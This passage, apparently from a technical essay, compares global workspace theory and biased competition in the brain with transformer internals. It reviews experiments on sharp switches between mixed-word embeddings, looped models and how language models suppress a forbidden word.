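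The J-space therefore settles first, and the rest of the state follows. This is compatible with workspace theory, because Dehaene and Naccache point out that ignition in the brain also amplifies the circuits that first extracted the information. But the whole state might be settling on one country anyway, and the J-lens directions might just show this most clearly because they leave out so much unrelated information.

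The switch occurs in Qwen3.6-27B as well as in Claude. Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the test on Qwen in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* and found a width of 0.10.

### Stable regions

Sharp boundaries also appear between inputs that are not rival interpretations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the state at the last word after the first layer and moved it in 50 steps from one prompt's value to the other's. At each step, they measured how far the model's final state had moved from its starting point.

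For three pairs like this one, the final state in Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. When the last words were close in meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the state changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the space of possible states contains large "stable regions" where the output hardly changes. Crossing from one region to another switched hundreds or thousands of the gates that control MLP neurons in the last layer, but the output jumped only once.

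The team then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. Several other model families showed similar results, but Gemma did not. When the researchers changed the state after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the jump was smoother but still there.

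Gurnee and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a winner-take-all pattern that parallels ignition, and describe it as a finding about middle layers. But Janiak's team mostly changed the state after the first layer and measured the result after the last, so the experiment doesn't show where between those layers the switch occurs. There is also little reason to expect the words "very" and "in" to compete for a workspace. They lead to different continuations, and a trained network responds to nearly any state close to one of them as it would to that word. If sharp boundaries are this common, finding one between two countries is weak evidence for a workspace.

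### Simpler explanations for the switch

One saturating step is enough to produce a boundary like Qwen's. Suppose a group of neurons scores A against B, and the difference in scores rises steadily from −20 for pure B to +20 for pure A. A softmax over the two scores gives

$$\text{share}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-40(\alpha-\alpha_0)}}$$

where the threshold $\alpha_0$ is 0.5. The share goes from 10% to 90% as $\alpha$ changes by 0.11. A local classifier that no other part of the model used would have the same curve.

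The two clusters could arise in the same way. A sentence that slightly favours A might have a threshold of 0.45, and one that favours B a threshold of 0.55. With an even mixture, the formula gives A a share of 0.88 in the first sentence and 0.12 in the second. These shares average 0.5 but lie far apart, even though both sentences follow smooth curves of the same shape.

Sergent's listeners heard the same faint vowel many times and noticed it only some of the time, so the variation came from their brains. A language model's forward pass, however, is deterministic apart from tiny rounding effects, so the same sentence with the same mixture always produces the same state. The clusters in the country experiment are therefore made up of different sentences. Researchers could get closer to the human experiment by running one sentence with one mixture many times, adding a little random noise to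 the state on each run. But noise would also split the output of any sharp classifier into two clusters, so finding two clusters would add little to what the sharp boundary already shows.

The mixed embeddings also differ from the model's training data, in which every text input consists of exact token embeddings. It would be useful for the model to treat a vector near the one for "France" as "France", much as a spelling corrector changes "Frnace" to "France". The model might therefore treat a mixed embedding as the nearest word because its vocabulary is discrete, without any competition between interpretations.

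Transformers don't settle on one option for every natural ambiguity. In the garden-path sentences that Hanna and Mueller studied, features for both parses were active at the same noun. OLMo3-7B finished the newspaper sentence with its prediction still divided between "Guardian" and "Times". Neither case strictly contradicts the idea that models settle on one reading all at once, since there is no reason for a model to choose a parse before the text resolves the ambiguity, and next-word probabilities are supposed to be graded.

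Ignition would differ from ordinary classification in what happens after the switch. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) defines ignition by two features: dependence on a threshold, and an abrupt change from local processing to processing with broad consequences. The country experiment tests only the first, because it measures the state at the mixed word and not what other parts of the model can do with that state.

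The same mixtures could test the second. Researchers could ask the model for the country's capital, currency and language after each one. If separate circuits each classify the word, the answers should switch at different mixtures, say 0.46 for the capital and 0.55 for the currency. If one shared selection determines what all the circuits receive, the answers should switch together, and the shared threshold should move from sentence to sentence. Switching together still wouldn't be conclusive, since an early layer could resolve the mixture into one country before any of the circuits read it. Researchers would also have to show that the circuits could use both countries before the switch and only one afterwards.

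### Is this ignition?

Dehaene and Naccache wrote most of their commentary before the country experiment was finished. Under the heading "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated", they asked for three kinds of evidence:

- A stimulus of graded strength, such as an image whose contrast gradually increases, should switch on J-space contents at a threshold, while earlier layers respond in proportion.
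- A stimulus exactly at the threshold should produce two clusters of responses across repeated runs.
- Holding one content should make it harder for another to enter.

They later added a note about the new results, describing the later layers as moving quickly to an "all-or-none" representation of one possibility, but kept the original heading. This makes sense, because the country experiment only partly meets their requests. It shows a threshold, but the overall evidence never gets weaker. As the proportion of one country falls, the other's rises, so there is always some country to detect. By contrast, listeners often had nothing to report after hearing Sergent's faintest vowels. The experiment therefore tests how the model chooses between two contents, not whether a weak content on its own enters all at once. The clusters are across sentences, not across runs, and the evidence on interference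 comes mainly from a mental calculation appearing less often when the model also had to think about a concept.

Gurnee and colleagues vary in how much they claim. In their introduction, they write that it is unclear whether competition for the J-space resembles the brain's ignition. In their discussion of theories of consciousness, they list a sharp transition among the workspace's properties and say that each property has an analogue in the J-space. For the sharp transition, their analogue is the appearance of J-space content over a fairly narrow range of layers. But ignition is a change with the strength of the evidence rather than with depth.

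They also report that features aligned with the J-space are active less often than average but more strongly, at least in the later part of the band, and call this consistent with "all-or-nothing ignition dynamics". The same pattern could arise without ignition. A feature for photosynthesis would be silent in most texts and strongly active in a few because most texts aren't about photosynthesis. Showing ignition would require the feature's activation to jump as evidence for photosynthesis increased in small steps. Graded strength wouldn't necessarily count against ignition. Dehaene and Naccache accept that contents of the workspace can vary in intensity, as Claude's representations of emotions do, as long as their presence is all-or-none.

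### The Ignition Index

Rahbar tried to reduce ignition to a single number that anyone could calculate for any model with layers. The Ignition Index is the steepness $\beta$ of the S-shaped curve that best fits how accurately classifiers can read a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from each layer $\ell$:

$$\text{accuracy}(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

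Here $\ell_0$ is the midpoint of the rise, and $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the accuracies before and after it. Going from 10% to 90% of the rise takes $\ln(81)/\beta \approx 4.39/\beta$ layers.

The index averaged 130.0 for nine ordinary transformers and 68.7 for two versions of Mamba, which has no attention and carries earlier text forward in a fixed-size state. Rahbar attributes the difference to attention, which can send information from any position to all later ones, and regards this as a form of global broadcast. The index averaged 113.1 with the real labels and 11.8 with shuffled ones.

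The difference from Mamba may be real, but the numbers are hard to interpret. An index of 130 implies that the rise takes 0.03 layers. Once a rise fits between two neighbouring layers, the data can't distinguish an index of 20 from one of 130, because there is nothing to measure between them. Rahbar gives the widths in "normalised layer units", so the 0.03 may instead be a fraction of the model's depth. That would be about one layer in a 32-layer model, which is still the smallest step the method can detect.

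Averaging makes this worse. The fitting program capped the index at 300, and 23% of the fits reached that limit. If one task gives 300 and another gives 0.5, their average of 150 implies a width of 0.03 layers, but the actual widths are 0.01 and 8.8. This may be why Rahbar lists a width of 16.6 for Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model whose index of 173 implies 0.03. Leaving out the fits at the limit lowers the averages to 77.2 for transformers and 36.4 for Mamba, so transformers still score higher. But the smaller Mamba scored 111, above GPT-2 Small (105) and the smallest Pythia model (60), which attention alone does not easily explain.

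A bigger problem is that the index measures steepness over layers, although the abstract describes the curve as a function of signal strength. The experiment varied signal strength by masking a larger or smaller share of the words, but the predicted sharpening didn't appear. On a test of grammatical agreement, several models had their steepest curves when the signal was weak or absent. Most of the fits that hit the limit also came from heavily masked text, where the classifiers did little better than guessing. An ignition measure shouldn't be highest when there is almost nothing to perceive. Rahbar suggests that weak information either arrives in a single layer or not at all, while strong information can build up gradually. That may be true, but it is close to the opposite of the original prediction.

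The two kinds of steepness diverge widely in Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs the same small block of layers many times. Rahbar had expected its loops to give it the highest index. Its index was 111.0 when measured over layers, which is below the transformers' average, but 234.8 when measured over repetitions of the block, which is higher than any other model's. When Wang and Reid gave Huginn a mixed word and varied the mixture, the width of the switch was 0.76, almost the 0.8 of a perfectly proportional response. Huginn therefore has the strongest ignition of any model tested when judged by its index over repetitions, but practically none when judged by the width of the switch. The width is much closer to what Sergent and colleagues tested in people.

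### Commitment in cortex and in language models

Ignition is also supposed to sustain itself. Thornhill looked for this in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) by separating the changes in a system's state caused by its input from those the system generates through its own recurrence. After checking the method on artificial systems, Thornhill applied it to cortical recordings made during perceptual and value-based decisions, and to five language models working out answers in several steps.

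Change was mostly self-generated in every set of brain recordings and mostly input-driven in all five models. When an animal committed to a perceptual decision, the self-generated part grew stronger, and its timing followed the commitment rather than the stimulus. The models had no comparable stable state to settle into and committed only at the output layer.

The contrast with cortex arises partly because a feedforward pass has no loops, so it can't generate change through recurrence. In Thornhill's own control, the measure separated recurrent from feedforward networks that were equally accurate and differed only in architecture. The measure therefore detects how a network is wired, and a feedforward network could fail this test even if it settled very sharply on one answer.

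The finding that models commit only at the output layer seems to conflict with the country experiment, where the state had settled by about layer 38, but the tasks are different. Recognizing which country a word names is an early step, while a model working through a multi-step problem can't commit to the final answer until it has done the earlier steps. The point of commitment also varies a great deal with the measure, as it did with the logit lens and competing methods. Thornhill says the study's central limitation is that committing to a decision differs from consciously perceiving something, so the result is only indirect evidence about ignition.

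### Can depth stand in for recurrence?

A stack of layers can amplify a small lead step by step, as a loop would. Suppose each layer applies the divisive normalization formula from the visual cortex to the two countries, A and B, with an exponent of 2 and no constant in the denominator. Each layer then squares the ratio between them. If A starts with a share of 0.55, its share rises to 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96 over four layers. If A starts at 0.51, its share reaches only 0.65 after four layers and takes two more to pass 0.9. The switch also gets sharper with depth. The range of starting shares that leaves A between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.8 wide before the first layer, and shrinks to 0.5, 0.27 and 0.14 over the first three layers.

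The country experiment looks broadly like this. The switch sharpened over many layers, and balanced mixtures took longer than clear ones to produce a recognizable country. No one has shown that the model's layers amplify the leading candidate in this way, but a feedforward network could do so. Dehaene and Naccache also accept that a network's depth could mimic the way brain activity develops over time.

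Models that run the same layers repeatedly allow a more direct comparison. Wang and Reid tested Huginn, which ran its four-layer core 16 times, and Ouro, which runs all 48 of its layers four times. In Ouro, harder questions took more loops to settle. When the question was about the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" led by the end of the first loop. When it was about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, words for footwear appeared in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. The sum 47 + 38 settled in the middle layers only in the fourth loop. Extra depth seems to act like extra processing time.

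Loops did not make the switch between mixed words any sharper, however:

| Model | Arrangement of layers | Width of the switch | Scrambled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 different layers | 0.10 | – |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 layers, run 4 times | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Ouro-2.6B after training on reasoning | 48 layers, run 4 times | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Huginn | 4-layer core, run 16 times | 0.76 | – |

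The looped models are about a tenth the size of Qwen, and Janiak and colleagues found that boundaries sharpen with model size, so the table can't show that loops make switching more gradual. It does show that loops are neither necessary nor sufficient for a sharp switch. In both versions of Ouro, the scrambled control switched more sharply than the real condition, which is another reason not to treat sharpness alone as a sign of ignition.

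Looping also did not make the winning content self-sustaining. Wang and Reid replaced a concept in Ouro's second loop to change the model's answer. When the answer didn't change, the new answer had typically risen to rank 7 by the end of that loop, then fallen to rank 44 by the fourth, as the later loops recomputed the original answer from the text and returned it to first place.

Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition. When the researchers cut off that supply halfway through, the median rank of the answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and soon reached chance level. When they substituted another prompt's encoding, the model switched to that prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last few repetitions remained. An ignited workspace should hold its content for a while after the stimulus is gone and keep other content out. Huginn does neither,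 so input can drive even a model with loops in much the way that Thornhill describes.

Once an ordinary transformer has settled on a candidate, that candidate persists only because it stays in the residual stream, which requires no ongoing activity. The brain has to keep neurons firing to hold a content, and this is part of what makes ignition exclusive, since the same neurons can't sustain two contents at once. A transformer can store "France" in one direction and "China" in another without this constraint. Depth can therefore replace recurrence as a way of amplifying one candidate, but it provides no comparable reason for the other to be suppressed.

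## Biased competition in the brain and instructed suppression in models

In the visual cortex, one object often suppresses another because the same neurons respond to both. This happens well before either object reaches a global workspace, and the viewer's goals influence which one wins. Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, called this biased competition. A language model is in a similar situation when a user asks for the capital of France but forbids the word "Paris". The question strongly favours "Paris" and the instruction works against it, so the instruction might influence the outcome as the viewer's goals do.

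### Objects that share a neuron

When people see a brief flash of letters and have to report the black ones, they are much less likely to report a particular black letter if the display contains two other black letters. White letters, which they can ignore, make hardly any difference. Capacity is therefore limited, but irrelevant objects don't always use it up. The limit seems to affect how people take objects in rather than how they remember or report them, because two objects that appear about a second apart no longer interfere with each other, even though the person still has to remember and respond to both at the end.

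Desimone and Duncan trace part of this limit to receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual scene that it responds to. Near the centre of gaze, a typical field is about 0.2 degrees wide in the primary visual cortex and 25 degrees wide at the end of the object-recognition pathway. A large field covers several objects at once, and the neuron's firing rate alone can't show which of them it is responding to. A colour-sensitive neuron might fire equally for one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones. Receptive fields are therefore a resource that objects have to compete for.

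Some biases in this competition come from the objects themselves, since new, bright or unusual things have an advantage. Others come from the task. Someone looking for a red pen keeps a short-term description of it in mind, called an attentional template, which favours objects that match. Desimone and Duncan therefore think attention emerges from many mechanisms that resolve competition, rather than working like a spotlight that illuminates one place.

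An experiment by Leonardo Chelazzi and colleagues shows how this competition unfolds over time. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to look at whichever of two new pictures matched it. At first, neurons in the temporal lobe that preferred one of the pictures responded to it whether or not it was the target. If the other picture was the target, their response collapsed within 200 milliseconds, about 100 milliseconds before the monkey's eyes moved. Neurons that preferred the target had already been firing more during the delay, which may be a trace of the template held in memory.

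### Two bars in one receptive field

The theory assumes that stimuli compete automatically and that attention then biases the competition. *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4* (Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone, 1999) tested the two assumptions separately. In the first experiment, monkeys looked at a central spot while coloured bars appeared in the receptive field of a neuron in V4, an intermediate visual area. One bar, the reference, stayed the same throughout a session. The other, the probe, could have any of four colours and four orientations. Each session had 60 trials with the reference alone, 240 with a probe alone and 240 with both.

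The researchers scaled each neuron's responses to its maximum and calculated two differences:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{probe} - \text{reference} \qquad \text{interaction} = \text{pair} - \text{reference}$$

Suppose a neuron's response is 0.8 to the reference alone and 0.2 to the probe alone. If the neuron added its inputs, its response to the pair would be more than 0.8. If the bars compete, its response should fall between the two, at 0.5 for example. Selectivity would then be −0.6 and interaction −0.3. Reynolds and colleagues found that adding the probe typically moved the neuron's response towards its response to the probe alone. A bar that weakly excites a neuron by itself can therefore reduce the neuron's response to a bar that excites it more strongly.

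The second experiment also covered the neighbouring area V2, and the monkeys had to watch one location for a diamond-shaped target. When that location was outside the receptive field, the response to the pair again tended to lie between the responses to the two bars. When the monkeys attended to one of the bars, the response to the pair moved towards the response to that bar alone. In the example, a response of 0.5 might rise to 0.7 when the monkey attends to the reference and fall to 0.3 when it attends to the probe, although the bars are the same.

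Attention seems to matter most when stimuli compete. In earlier recordings by Moran and Desimone, attention had no effect on a V4 neuron if its receptive field contained only one of the two stimuli. Brad Motter did find effects with a single stimulus in the field, but only when the rest of the display was crowded. Desimone and Duncan suggest that the crowding may have increased the competition.

### Attention as a multiplier

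In 2009, John Reynolds and David Heeger recast biased competition as a form of divisive normalization. In their model, attention multiplies the input from the attended stimulus before the activity of the whole pool divides it. A simplified version for one neuron and two stimuli is

$$R = \frac{a_1 w_1 s_1 + a_2 w_2 s_2}{\sigma + a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2}$$

where $s$ is the strength of a stimulus, $w$ is how well it suits the neuron, and $a$ is 1 unless the animal attends to it. With $s = 10$ for both stimuli, $w_1 = 0.9$, $w_2 = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the first stimulus alone gives 0.82, the second alone gives 0.27, and the pair gives 0.57. If attention triples the input from the first stimulus, the response to the pair rises to 0.73. If it triples the input from the second, the response falls to 0.44. When the first stimulus is alone, tripling its input raises the response only from 0.82 to 0.87,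 because the denominator grows almost as fast as the numerator. (A faint stimulus would gain more.) The goal only has to strengthen what is relevant, and the division weakens the rest.

An attention head in a transformer can do much the same thing. Adding $b$ to one of its scores multiplies that score's term in the softmax by $e^b$ before the division. If a head scores "Mary" and "John" equally, each gets half its attention. If an earlier component lowers the score of "John" by 2, that term shrinks to 14% of its former size and "John" gets 12% of the attention. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small bias the name movers in roughly this way. But the bias in that task comes from a repeated name, whereas an attentional template comes from a goal, so an explicit instruction is a closer match.

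### When the model must not say the obvious word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers, 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is". Each prompt appeared both with and without an instruction not to use the answer word. The word's probability without the ban, $P_0$, shows how strong the candidate is. The chance that the model would say the word despite the ban increased with $P_0$:

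$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

The curve gives 5% for a word the model would almost never have produced and 45% for one it would almost certainly have produced. It fits the averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

Rana compared successes and failures on prompts where the forbidden word was a strong candidate ($P_0$ of at least 0.8). Measured with the logit lens, the word's probability was very low before layer 22. Without the ban, it then rose almost identically in the two groups, ending at 0.93 and 0.94. With the ban, it still rose at first in the successes, peaking around layer 25 before falling to 0.22, but in the failures it kept rising to 0.86.

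The direct effects in the last layer suggest that the ban works more by reducing support for the forbidden word than by subtracting from its logit. Attention lowered the logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The MLPs raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, so they account for most of the difference. Gemma handled negated questions similarly, mostly by not raising "Madrid". The logit figures cover only the forbidden word, not the alternatives.

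Rana also inserted the state at the answer position from the run without the ban into the run with the ban. Inserting it after the last layer must restore the original prediction, and in the successes this raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.38. Inserting it after layer 24 or 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers can therefore suppress the word even when they receive a state that developed without the ban, presumably because their attention heads can still attend to the instruction at earlier positions.

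Attention to the forbidden word doesn't explain the failures. At the answer position, the model attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Naming the word in the ban sometimes backfired, raising its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a prompt counts as one only if the model's preferred answer contains the forbidden word.

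### Does the forbidden concept fade?

People who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model requests such as "Describe an arctic environment" alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. Classifiers then estimated from the model's internal states how strongly each of 17 concepts was present, on a scale from 0 to 1.

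When the researchers averaged the states over all positions, the classifier's score in layer 1 was 0.79 after a ban, 0.76 after an instruction to include the concept and 0.16 when the prompt didn't mention it. The first two scores are unsurprisingly high, because both instructions contain the words "white bear". The last position is more informative. A ban raised the score there from 0.39 to 0.67 in layer 3, whereas an instruction to include the concept left it at 0.37. In deeper layers the effect of the ban faded, while the concept stayed detectable after an instruction to include it. A banned concept may therefore weaken at the position where the model generates its next token, but remain detectable elsewhere in the prompt.

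On average, the words for the concept received slightly less attention after a ban than after an instruction to include it (1.0% against 1.2%). Banning the concept also didn't reliably draw more attention to it than banning something unrelated, although that comparison had only seven pairs of prompts. Some heads differed from the average, such as head 4 in layer 14, which gave the concept 6.8 percentage points more attention after a ban than after an instruction to include it. Such a head might help the model track what is banned, but word order could explain part of the difference, because the concept comes at the end of "Do not mention white bear" and in the middle of "Include white bear in the description". Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't ablate the head, so they can't say whether it helps the model obey the ban.

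They also report that forbidden concepts influence what the model writes even when it avoids the words, but the evidence is weak. Answers written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers written without one, with similarity scores of 0.285 and 0.273, but banning an unrelated concept gave a higher score of 0.297. If anything, answers were closer in meaning to white bears when the model was told to avoid flowers than when it was told to avoid white bears.

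In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence without thinking about an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested 40 concepts, and the forbidden concept reached the top five in the J-lens readout at some point in nearly every trial, as it did when Claude was told to think about it. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of the trials with a ban, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, but neither appeared when the model was free to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model monitoring its own thinking. They haven't shown that failing to suppress the concept causes these words to appear, and the instruction alone might cause them.

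In a related experiment, suppression depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. Mentioning a concept brought it into the J-space on most trials, and telling the model not to think about the concept hardly reduced that rate. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task reduced the rate much more, although the concept still appeared more often than when the prompt didn't mention it. The model can therefore suppress a concept to some extent, and does so better when the instruction gives no reason to monitor for it.

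### Avoiding a concept can require representing it

Another experiment from the same paper suggests why a forbidden concept might need to stay active. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb ...". They asked Claude to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did not describe. For the main comparison, they kept 63 items on which Claude did both tasks reliably. They ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept, here "France", in either the early or the late part of the J-space's middle band.

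Ablating the representation of France in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in response to either question, as expected if these layers prepare the output. Ablating it in early layers left the model's ability to name France largely intact, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. Ablating another concept of the same kind by an equal amount had a much smaller effect, so general damage doesn't explain the result. The model seems to use the early representation of France to keep "France" out of the answer. The researchers had selected items that the model handled well, so the failure rate started low, and a fivefold increase doesn't mean that the model usually failed.

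If an experimenter makes a distracting bar fainter, the bar has less influence on the neuron and the target wins more easily. Gurnee and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they weakened "France" in the early layers, which made the model more likely to output it. Here the representation of the forbidden concept competes with the alternatives but also identifies what to suppress, much as copy suppression needs the repeated word to be present in order to lower its score.

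In Chelazzi's experiment, the monkey remembered the picture it was looking for, and the other picture lost because it didn't match. The monkey didn't need to know in advance what the distractor would be. By contrast, the instruction "Do not say Paris" specifies which response to suppress but not which one to give. A closer human parallel is a task in which people try to avoid a response they have just been primed to give. Psychologists have used success at this as a sign of conscious processing, because people can give the primed response without being aware of what prompted it, but avoiding it seems to require awareness.

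An instruction describing the desired answer would be more like an attentional template. Rana suggests replacing bans with positive descriptions, but hasn't tested this. If a model were asked for a nickname for the French capital, it might produce "City of Light" without having to detect "Paris". Repeating the early ablation with such instructions would show whether avoiding a word still depends on representing it.

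### Which parts of biased competition have a counterpart

An attention head is partly analogous to the shared receptive field. Its output blends what it copies from different positions, much as a V4 neuron's response to two bars lies between its responses to each bar alone. But other heads can attend to the candidate that loses in one head, and later layers can still read both candidates from the residual stream. In the visual system, by contrast, later areas of the object pathway receive much of their input through V4, where attention has already reduced the distractor's influence.

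Evidence that candidate answers inhibit one another is weaker, because Rana's results don't show it. The prompts had one natural answer, so the forbidden word had no strong rival. In the visual cortex, attention should have little effect on a strong stimulus without a rival, yet in the successful cases forbidding the word cut its probability from 0.93 to 0.22. The instruction seems to act on one candidate rather than shift the competition between two. A better test would adapt the one suggested for "Google" and "Apple" by using questions with two good answers and forbidding one.

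The instruction does provide a top-down bias, since it changes the answer to the same question, but it works differently from a goal in the brain, which can act on visual neurons before anything appears. Desimone and Duncan report that V4 neurons fire more when a monkey is attending to their receptive field, even while the field is empty. A transformer has no standing activity before the next word arrives, which is why Dehaene and Naccache describe it as working only in a "reactive mode". The instruction remains in the text, and attention retrieves it at later positions where it is relevant. A ban can only affect the processing of text that follows it, so it must come before a question to change how the model processes the question's words.

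The brain also coordinates competition across areas, so an object that wins in the areas for recognition tends to win in those for location and movement. Neurons that control eye movements, for example, also respond less to distractors. Damage to any of several regions on one side of the brain can make a patient overlook objects on the opposite side, especially when another object competes for attention on the same side as the damage. Desimone and Duncan take this as a sign that losing an advantage in one system affects others.

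The avoidance experiment shows no such coordination in Claude. "France" loses the competition at the output while an earlier process still uses it, and ablating "France" has opposite effects at the two depths. The brain's coordination is imperfect, since objects people are trying to ignore can still partly activate a response.
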